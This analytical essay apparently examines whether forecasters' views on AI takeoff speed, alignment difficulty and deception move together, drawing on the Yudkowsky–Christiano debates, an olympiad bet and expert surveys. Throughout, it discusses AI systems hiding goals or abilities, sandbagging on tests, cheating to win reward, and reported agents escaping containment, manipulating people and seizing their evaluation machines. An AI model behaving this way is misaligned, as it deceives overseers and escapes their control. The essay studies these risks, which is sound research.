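In his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), MIRI alignment researcher Max Harms pointed out that the AI in the book's takeover story can't improve itself much until humans have already lost. He said the authors wrote it that way on purpose, to show that they didn't need an intelligence explosion. He also thought Collier was treating "continuous" as though it meant "slow". The scenario *AI 2027* extended visible trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion.

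Harms then rejected Collier's inference that continuous progress would give people extra tries. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have just noticed. Everything people had learned from earlier spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they would still have only one attempt, because a miss would kill everyone. He agreed that studying weaker AIs for a long time would help, but he didn't count failures with them as tries at aligning superintelligence, which he expected to be harder.

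In the comments, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to say the argument needed a classic intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. In the book's story, the AI thinks for sixteen hours overnight, and by morning it has a plan, which its overseers can't detect, to take over the world. A commenter defending the book replied that the story involves three engineering advances, much like the changes between recent generations of OpenAI's models. Even this commenter put the story at about the 80th percentile of strangeness, given current trends.

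Collier also questioned whether any particular level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over, because that depends on what everyone else can do, including people with their own AIs, and on slow work such as biological experiments. Her main objection was to Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. She would have agreed with a book that called the risk unacceptably high. She thought gradual progress gave people a real chance, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had to show that it gave them none. Harms accepted that the book doesn't show we would certainly die.

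Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't guarantee a second chance. A smooth curve that starts below a line and ends above it must cross the line somewhere, and the first AI above the line may make mistakes that nobody can undo. But the comparison with an asteroid doesn't show how likely that one attempt is to fail, which depends a great deal on earlier practice. Christiano had made this distinction in a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong post that collects several reviewers' complaints. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can't learn anything from earlier failures.

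In the comments on Harms's essay, Barnett doubted that there would be a critical try. He compared AI to genetically engineered humans. If the technology kept improving, these people would eventually surpass everyone else in every way, but there would be no single day when somebody built "the superhuman". They would gradually take over more of the jobs, wealth and political offices. He expected control to pass to AI in the same way, with developers releasing imperfect systems and correcting the faults in later ones.

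Another commenter thought this missed how people can lose control without noticing. Five years earlier, little of the stock market's value had depended on AI investment, but people in the same comment section were now citing that value as a reason not to ban AI development. The point of no return could come long before anything that looks like a takeover. Barnett's scenario avoids the single fatal test, but it depends on people keeping the ability and the will to correct mistakes, and a slow transfer of power could erode both.

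Yudkowsky had answered similar hopes with a story he told Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If you raise a dragon in your city, it will one day be strong enough to burn the city down, and your experience with the baby dragon has to carry over correctly to the adult the first time. He argued that it makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, or whether there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners, because at some point mistakes become fatal.

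Shlegeris agreed that this move always carries risk, but he objected to Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that it would probably fail. He compared it to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia even though the two places differ. He then separated the level of ability at which AIs start wanting to take over from the level at which they could succeed. If AIs want to take over long before they could succeed, people can study the problem while it is fairly harmless. If the ability comes long before the desire, people can get help from very capable AIs that aren't plotting against them. The worst case is that AIs reach both levels at nearly the same time.

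A faster takeoff leaves people less time between the two levels. If the levels are six points apart on some scale of ability, people have three years between them when AI gains two points a year, but only three months when it gains 24. Shlegeris thought that three years with roughly human-level AIs would make a takeover about a third as likely. He expected people to use the time to investigate misalignment, do alignment research with the AIs' help, and give the AIs jobs that people wouldn't trust a superintelligence to do. The philosopher Will MacAskill similarly complained that the book skipped over the period when humans and one generation of AI could work together on aligning the next.

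Another reason not to treat gradual progress as a guarantee comes from a commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, who brought up the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart because cold rubber seals let hot gas escape. Engineers can improve a seal gradually, but during a launch it either holds or fails. If some part of alignment is like this, people could make steady progress on it and still fail completely.

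The link between gradual progress and easier alignment is therefore also probabilistic. Collier's "it follows" was too strong, but a sudden takeoff supports the claim that we will *certainly* fail much more than the claim that we might.

### From sudden progress to deception

I can find no direct link between the speed of takeoff and whether an AI has a motive to deceive people. An AI with goals that its developers would want to remove has the same reason to hide them whether its abilities came from one breakthrough or from ten years of small improvements.

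Speed matters more to whether people catch the deception. Yudkowsky expected an AI to plot openly before it learned to hide its plots. That stage might last for years in a gradual takeoff, but in a very sudden one it might end before anyone had read the logs. A sudden takeoff therefore makes undetected deception more likely, though not certain.

A longer takeoff could also make deception likelier, because it gives developers more opportunities to train away the plots they can see. Yudkowsky had warned Tallinn that such training may only teach an AI to conceal its plots. The extra years help if developers instead use them to find out why their AIs plot.

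Harms suggested that even a long clumsy stage might be uninformative, because an AI that clearly can't take over has no use for thoughts about taking over and so may not have them. The first AI able to take over might then also be the first to put much effort into scheming, even if it were only slightly more capable than the AI before it. Harms thought it was hard to say whether this would happen. In Shlegeris's terms, the two levels would coincide because planning a takeover becomes worthwhile only when the AI can carry it out.

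Another participant in the thread with the dragons was more hopeful, and gave about a 60% chance that AIs won't scheme in the vast majority of situations until some time after they have overtaken the best human experts at nearly everything. The same person gave about a 35% chance that this will happen and that people will also have enough time to hand alignment research over to those AIs successfully. So even for someone who thinks early deception is unlikely, a successful handover still depends a good deal on how much time people have.

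Oversight can also fail suddenly without a jump in abilities. A commenter on Harms's essay imagined an earnest AI whose thoughts are checked by an overseer with no sense of humour. If the AI picks up sarcasm, its words will mean something different from before, and the overseer may not notice. This could happen without the AI becoming more capable or intending to fool anyone.

### From deception to an apparent jump

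Deception could make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose an AI's real ability rises by ten points a year. It does its best on tests until it reaches 50 points, then deliberately keeps scoring 50 until its real ability reaches 90. If it then starts doing its best again, its developers would see a jump of 40 points after four years of flat scores.

An AI can produce a similar surprise by hiding only its intentions. According to another commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, developers might think their alignment training works when earlier versions of their AI have been scheming for a long time. They then run a version that is only slightly stronger, but strong enough to take over, and it does. In this scenario, the AI's behavior changes suddenly even though everyone knew roughly how capable it was.

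So deception is probabilistically linked to jumps in AI's effects on the world and in its measured abilities, but not to jumps in its actual abilities. Christiano's investment argument concerns actual abilities and the money they earn, so hidden intentions wouldn't refute it. Hidden abilities would be a bigger problem for his argument, because his trend lines are based on what people observe. But an AI would have to hide its abilities at work as well as in tests, and if rival companies had equally capable AIs, those would have to hide theirs too.

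The post's author didn't think this could justify near-certainty of doom. Deception depends on a series of assumptions, such as that the AI has intentions and that they are bad, and every one of them would have to be very likely. Five independent assumptions that were each 90% likely would all hold only 59% of the time (0.9^5). For all five to hold 99% of the time, each would need a probability of about 99.8%. The assumptions probably aren't independent, since an AI with bad goals is also more likely to have a reason to hide them, so 59% may be too low. The argument is still a good one against an estimate of 99%, which its author said was the only target.

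People's beliefs about deception also affect how much comfort they should take from a gradual takeoff. Shlegeris hoped to study AIs that want to take over before they are able to, which requires noticing that they want to. He thought people would have a pretty good chance of noticing while the AIs were much worse than humans at most things. Someone who expects AIs to become good liars early can accept everything Christiano said about smooth progress and still expect people to learn very little from studying these weaker AIs.

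## When new evidence arrived after 2021, did the participants' views shift together?

Hardly anyone changed their mind during the three months of the logs, but the participants have had plenty of reasons to since then. If one belief drives the rest, a person who revises their view of takeoff should also revise their views of alignment and deception, even when the new evidence bears only on takeoff. Christiano is the best person to test this on because he wrote out his disagreements with Yudkowsky in 2022, said in advance how one result would change his mind, and explained his views again at length in November 2026.

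### What Christiano conceded in June 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of "lethalities", his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone on anything like the current path. Christiano replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 points of agreement and a larger number of disagreements, mostly stated without argument. On each of the three questions, he accepted one worrying claim and rejected a stronger one.

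| | Christiano accepted | Christiano rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Once AI has a large impact, the world will probably become unrecognisable within years, and possibly months | AI's abilities will rise sharply when it crosses some threshold, such as being able to improve itself |
| Alignment | No current plan is likely to work without a lot of changes | People can learn nothing useful from failures before the first critical try |
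| Deception | A capable AI with almost any goal might do well in training to keep its influence | AI will hide how capable it is while it waits to cause trouble |

Christiano had already expected a very fast final stage in 2021, with AI output doubling every year and then every few months, so accepting that claim later didn't mean he had changed his mind. He now added that AI might go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it over a few years. He still thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong to expect sharp gains in ability, and he found Yudkowsky's claims about thresholds even less plausible than his claims about speed.

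Christiano did think that a very fast takeoff would make alignment harder. He also thought Yudkowsky's case relied on AI improving itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment research. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky didn't believe this, Yudkowsky's arguments about the problem people have to solve appeared to be wrong.

Christiano thought nobody yet knew how hard alignment was. He didn't see MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility as much evidence that it was hard, because society had put very little effort into the problem and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. He also thought animal breeding was a better comparison than evolution, which Yudkowsky had used with Shah, because developers choose what they train for. He expected that humans bred to be friendly and corrigible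 would quite likely be so across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

Breeding is a better comparison than evolution, but it is weakest when AIs can deceive their developers. Breeders select dogs by how they behave, and the dogs don't know they are being bred. Christiano had accepted that, beyond some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all do what training rewards, so a developer could learn little about their motives from their behaviour.

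Christiano's views on deception are more consistent than they may seem. An AI loses no reward by hiding its goals but loses a lot by hiding its abilities, since training keeps rewarding impressive work. He therefore expected that before any AI could design nanomachines, people would have seen one do something slightly less impressive. He also thought researchers could study in advance how an AI might fake good behaviour. Yudkowsky had argued that this problem might appear late and conceal others. Christiano replied that this hardly changes the overall odds, because people will die anyway if they fail to solve it and can go on to study the other problems if they succeed.

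The list also records two changes of mind by Christiano, who became gloomier about institutions and more hopeful about one technique in the same few years. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, but COVID lowered his confidence. Meanwhile, five years of progress in language models had brought him to about even odds that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when it mattered, which would be good for safety.

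The LessWrong review *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two men as representing opposite ends of a single axis. The 19 agreements don't fit well on that axis, and neither does the view of one commenter on the review. The commenter expected gradual, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence, and thought the real difference was how hard it would be to stop at an AI that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. Anyone who wants such an AI to help with alignment needs to be able to stop there.

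### The olympiad forecast

The only forecasting question Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano restated the numbers from their November exchange. He gave an 8% chance that, for at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal under its time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which was usually problem 6 under his rules.

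Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on mathematics after finding little else to bet on. Yudkowsky recalled naming several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a four-year doubling of the world economy, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he didn't expect many such programmers, and he expected $10 trillion training runs only after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI.

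Yudkowsky's probability for a gold medal was twice Christiano's (0.16 / 0.08 = 2), so Christiano said that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's (0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1).

Christiano said beforehand how a gold would change his beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might go from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change is larger than one bit of evidence would produce, since one bit would take 30% to about 46%. He thought a gold would show that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on gradual scaling.

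In the post, Christiano imagines moving 20 percentage points towards a hard takeoff, but he mentions no corresponding change in his views on alignment or deception. This is only weak evidence against a tight bundle, because he was writing about a mathematics contest and may just have kept to the subject. Four months later he wrote that a fast transition makes alignment harder.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In July 2021 the median forecast for an AI winning gold had been 2043. Neither model solved problem 6, a hard combinatorics question, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance didn't happen.

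Shortly before the contest, someone who was evidently Christiano commented on a forecasting market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* He wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. In 2021 he had mainly worried that an old-fashioned theorem prover might get lucky with an easy set of problems, and had thought a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve hard, one-off combinatorics problems. The market resolved on 9 December 2025, and a commenter on the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

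Yudkowsky clearly won the bet, but the result is poor evidence about takeoff. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold. Christiano had also said in advance that the forecast had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because companies had never invested much in proving theorems. Beating his forecast also didn't require Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence. One commenter thought most deep learning researchers would have put the chance of a gold even higher than Yudkowsky's 16%, which made Christiano uneasy about the bet.

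When the market resolved, another commenter admitted losing track of which beliefs had produced the disagreement. The commenter thought people were treating slow timelines and smooth takeoff as the same view because Christiano seemed to hold both. A gold in 2025 is surprisingly early, but AI can arrive earlier than expected without arriving in a jump.

Christiano's timelines had changed before the gold medal. In *Paul Christiano*, a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave probabilities of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If he meant the same kind of AI as before, he had already reached the probability he thought a gold medal might move him to.

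### Newer evidence on continuity

In 2026 METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast AI models were improving at tasks that are easy to score. METR put the rate at about 1.9 times the earlier pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), a Japanese article about Christiano's warnings.

The main cause of the acceleration seems to be Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, the result fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, because Christiano expected progress to speed up continuously as AI took over more of the research. Shulman had said that a huge kink caused by one discovery would favour Yudkowsky, and this doesn't look like one. But Yudkowsky expected the jump near the end, so a smooth acceleration beforehand doesn't refute him. METR also couldn't publish some of the data, and the estimate covers only one company and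 tasks that are easy to score. Even so, the estimate and AI's recent surge in mathematics together persuaded Christiano that superintelligence could plausibly arrive within six to twelve months.

### Christiano in 2026

By November 2026 Christiano was much more worried. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

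*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) puts the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The two sets of figures roughly agree. A one-third chance of superintelligence and a one-half chance of losing control of it give 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%, though Christiano didn't present this calculation and the coin flip isn't limited to one year.

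Christiano's coin-flip estimate is not directly comparable to the 10% he gave AI Impacts in 2019. The 10% was his estimate of how much worse the future would be, in expectation, because people failed to align AI. He gave the coin-flip odds on the assumption that developers take few precautions, and he hopes they will take more. Even so, he has clearly become more pessimistic.

His reasons bear on all three questions. On speed, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he regarded October's surge of AI advances in mathematics as greater than the previous decade's. He called the surge a warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He said the two fields are alike and companies are investing far more in automating AI research. On deception, he argued in the lectures that current training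 produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. On alignment, according to Patel's summary of the interview, he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

He expects that grading models' work better and fixing the ways they cheat will help for the next few generations. After that, he hopes AIs will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion. He and Ngo had also hoped for help from AI in 2021, but he now expects to need it in the middle of the most dangerous period, with little time to check it. Checking may also be harder than he once thought. In 2022 he wrote that verifying work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. BetaKit reports that by October 2026 he was predicting that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard"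 for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI to review other AI.

He reports that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes stop but sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is especially relevant to the 2021 debate because Yudkowsky had warned Tallinn that training away visible plots might only teach an AI to hide them. Cheating on a test is much less serious than plotting a takeover, but the mechanism is the one Yudkowsky described.

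Christiano has changed his views on several questions at once, partly for a shared reason. He thinks that if AI research automates itself quickly, people will quite likely lose control of the systems at some point, because their security, governance and risk assessment aren't ready for that pace. This argument explicitly links fast takeoff to the danger of misaligned AI. His evidence that models are dishonest came separately, from watching them cheat, and he might have become nearly as worried about deception if progress had stayed slow. The same generation of AI models provided evidence of both faster progress and cheating, which would make his views move together even if he saw no link between them.

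It is less clear whether Christiano has changed his mind about jumps. He told Patel there was "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth, but he was talking about how society would cope. He also still reasons from trends. In the lectures, he used progress since 2018 to suggest that in another four years there might be billions of AIs that outperform the best humans at everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano described was remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

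The timing may matter more than Mowshowitz's remark implies, because Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires the world economy to complete a four-year doubling before output explodes. The economy is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and output then exploded, there would be no time for that doubling. The economy would have behaved roughly as Yudkowsky predicted, even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly. Christiano could reply that factories take years to build no matter who designs them, which might leave time for the doubling. But Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that AI progress had doubled, and such a gap is easier to explain on Yudkowsky's view of the economy than on the one Christiano defended in 2021.

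Christiano doesn't seem to have picked up his new views from colleagues either. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he argued, speaking for himself, that companies including OpenAI should pause work on better algorithms until they could keep their models and research secret.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares were already close to certain of disaster in 2021, so they had little room to become more pessimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they hold the same views on alignment and deception as before. They argue that AI built with anything like current techniques will end up with a strange mix of motives that nobody chose, and that people get only one try at a superintelligence. In the book's takeover story, the AI hides its plans from its overseers.

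The book assumes less about takeoff than Yudkowsky argued for in 2021. Its story doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion, though Collier thought it still needed a sudden jump in AI ability. If Yudkowsky is right that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, evidence of gradual progress shouldn't make him less worried about alignment, and there is no sign that it has.

A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. The post recounts how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. It also describes groups of agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and get internet access, and a similar incident at Anthropic in which AI manipulated people. According to the post, OpenAI said little about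 the problem in public until the end of July, and in August it turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied. That delay of at least two months bears on whether people will notice misbehaviour in time, although it may reflect what OpenAI chose to disclose more than what it knew.

These events resemble the early warning that Yudkowsky described to Tallinn, in which an AI misbehaves openly before it learns to hide. He had expected people to waste the warning. But Shah had agreed in 2021 that a visible warning of this general kind would come eventually, and Christiano had always expected weaker systems to fail first, so the incidents don't show who was right about alignment. In one incident, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He said the main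 differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

The results of developers' attempts to correct this behavior will be better evidence. If they can find out why the agents behaved this way and train later ones not to, Shah's hope of learning from weaker AI will look much stronger. Yudkowsky's forecast will look much stronger if the next agents behave the same way but more carefully.

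### Cotra, Ngo, Shah and Shulman

Cotra has become more explicit about how fast AI might change the world. In an interview recorded in October 2025, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, she argued that an intelligence explosion may be approaching. She wanted better early warning, more transparency from AI companies, and a plan to use AI labour on the problems that AI creates. That plan makes sense only if AI becomes useful before it becomes uncontrollable, so she still holds the hope that separated Ngo and Christiano from Yudkowsky, even though she expects faster progress. The only clear change in her views, if there was one, was about speed. She said too little about her own views on alignment in 2021 for anyone to measure a change there.

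In the same interview, she said that how much a person expects AI to accelerate research is a good guide to their views on its risks, and that experts disagree about AI's impact by a factor of a thousand. Views on acceleration and risk are therefore bundled in a sense, but the link is how much change a person expects from AI, and a person can expect enormous change whether they think progress will be smooth or sudden.

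Ngo's views changed mainly on deception. In 2021 he doubted that a scientific AI would know it was an AI in training. A year later he wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. The paper argues that capable AI is likely to understand its own situation, because that understanding helps it earn reward, and could learn to behave deceptively as a result. Ngo thus became more worried about one of the three questions because of an argument about what training rewards, which would apply at any takeoff speed.

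Shah's position has changed less, but he has connected two of the questions more openly. He led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities won't leap ahead when computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption lets researchers test their methods on today's systems and correct them as AI improves, so evidence of a large jump should make Shah less confident in the plan. He and the others seldom spelled out this kind of dependence in 2021. The plan also includes monitoring that should limit the harm if a model turns out to be misaligned, so he wasn't relying on good behaviour carrying over from training.

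In a long interview with Patel in 2023, Shulman made much the same case for an intelligence explosion as he had to Yudkowsky, with AI doing more and more of the research that improves AI. He also discussed how people might detect deception, but he had barely touched on this in the logs, so there is little to compare his later views with. Tallinn, Karnofsky, Bensinger and Barnes present a similar problem, because they answered too few of the three questions in 2021 for anything they say now to show whether their answers moved together.

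## Do surveys of more people show the same pattern?

Only four people in the logs gave something like a full set of answers, and nobody asked them all the same questions. Surveys can put the same questions to everyone, including people who have never argued with Yudkowsky. But even the most relevant surveys don't have separate questions on takeoff, alignment and deception, so each tests only part of the supposed bundle.

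### Carlsmith's reviewers

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy wrote a report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

1. Timelines: people can build, and afford, AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power (65%).
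2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build it (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways than one that does but still looks attractive to use (40%).
4. Costly failures: misaligned systems do at least a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: they end up disempowering humanity (40%).
6. Catastrophe: this amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

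Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Open Philanthropy collected reviews, and twelve reviewers let it publish theirs. The instructions reproduced in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) allowed short answers, so some of the probabilities may be quick guesses.

The table shows the ten reviewers who gave separate numbers for alignment difficulty and the two premises after it.

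| Reviewer | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Costly failures | Disempowerment | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
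| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Reviewers who gave a high number for one premise often gave high numbers for others, but not always. A rank correlation is 1 if two columns put people in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation is 0.83 between alignment difficulty and disempowerment, 0.60 between timelines and alignment difficulty, and 0.10 between alignment difficulty and costly failures. If ten people's answers on two premises were unrelated, the correlation would still be above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in 20, so only the 0.83 is clearly more than chance.

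The anonymous engineer and Wallace both put the overall risk at 2%, but their estimates for the individual steps were nearly opposite. The engineer thought alignment would probably be hard, but expected warning shots to prevent costly failures. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such AI by 2070, but thought costly failures were almost certain if people did build it and alignment was hard.

The structure of the questions also lets us test for a root crux. Carlsmith asked reviewers how likely disempowerment was, supposing that alignment was hard and that AI had already done enormous damage. If they had disagreed only about those two things, their answers should have been similar, but they ranged from 0.5% to 95%.

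None of the six premises is about takeoff speed, but reviewers raised it in their objections. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned AI fairly easily unless there was a foom or many AIs kept up a deception together for a long time, so his optimism about correction depended on his views on both takeoff and deception.

### Soares's numbers

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used a shorter version of the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his hope came from the chance that AGI would take longer than he expected.

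Soares also stated his view of takeoff more plainly than in the logs, writing that an AI's abilities probably don't grow continuously with the depth and quality of its thinking. Like Yudkowsky, he didn't expect 90% of the necessary understanding to bring 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied, as Christiano had, that early aeroplanes improved gradually, though he found it plausible that a tenfold larger AI model might think much better. Carlsmith suspected that the speed of takeoff, and how easily one AI could overpower everyone else, were important sources of their disagreement. Soares thought it plausible that they disagreed about whether general intelligence would affect the world much more than narrow skills.

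This is close to the disagreement about shallow and deep thinking that recurred in the logs. But Soares also expected society to respond so incompetently that people would probably fail even if alignment wasn't all that hard. He could become convinced that alignment was easier than he thought and still be very pessimistic.

Soares also objected to multiplying the premises' probabilities at all, because people may forget to assume the earlier premises are true, or may avoid giving very high probabilities, and small errors add up. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objected that Carlsmith had asked how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state in which one was very unlikely. Some of the difference between reviewers' totals may therefore come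 from how they handled the format.

In 2023, 21 superforecasters answered much the same questions. As a group, they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for timelines (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%), but much lower ones for costly failures (25%), disempowerment (5%) and catastrophe (40%). They put the overall risk at 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate, even though they thought alignment was more likely to be hard. These are group figures, so they don't show how any one person's answers were related.

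### People who already worked on the risk

In 2021, Bensinger surveyed people much like those in the logs. According to *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, he wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked one question about the risk from too little technical safety research and another about the risk from AI not doing what the people deploying it intended. Both questions are about the size of the danger, so the answers can't show whether people who expected a jump also expected deception. He warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied.

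Two years later, Bensinger made a one-page chart on which people could mark their probabilities for various claims. He wanted people to be more specific because he thought online arguments about AI had become too much about which tribe someone belonged to. Of the people in the logs, only Bensinger clearly filled in the chart. Audrey Tang, then a Taiwanese government minister, thought AI would become able to disempower humanity within ten years of surpassing the best human scientists, but wouldn't do it. One of the claims was that the first AI to surpass those scientists would disempower humanity within three months. A reader pointed out that this combined a fast takeoff with misalignment, so someone could give it a low probability because they expected a slow takeoff, aligned AI, or both.

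AI Impacts asked about takeoff more directly in its 2019 interviews with Christiano, Shah, Hanson, Ernest Davis and Adam Gleave. All five seemed to expect a takeoff without a sudden jump. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up, and Christiano and Gleave mentioned this reason too. For these three, their views on takeoff probably did support their views on alignment. But since none of the five expected a jump, we can't tell from the interviews whether people who expect one are less hopeful.

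In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential risk estimated when AGI would arrive and how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Even among people who agree that the danger is serious, the date someone expects AGI is a weak predictor of how worried they are.

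### The search for a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more direct attempt to find the source of a disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

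The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The institute asked both groups to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could narrow their disagreement, then estimated how much each would narrow it. The question expected to narrow it most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction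 of roughly 5%.

An average this small can include a large change of mind, so an unlikely event could still settle much of an argument. In one of the institute's illustrations, a concerned person starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, their estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates still average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as they must for a consistent forecaster.

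The two groups mostly cared about different cruxes. The concerned group wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power. Investigating what one group was unsure about would often have done little to persuade the other. Near-term economic effects, which Christiano, Shulman and Yudkowsky had argued about for days, weren't a strong crux for either group.

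This result is evidence against a single root crux that people could observe by 2030. It is much weaker evidence against a deeper crux, because the study looked for events with a deadline. For example, Yudkowsky's claim that useful planning and dangerous planning need the same kind of thinking might explain many of his forecasts, even if nobody could turn it into a good forecasting question for 2030.

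The groups did differ greatly on a question close to takeoff. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics seem to have expected centuries between very capable AI and AI in charge, far longer than any gap Christiano and Yudkowsky debated. A commenter objected that the question's wording might include people freely choosing to follow good advice from AI, so the two dates may not refer to the same event.

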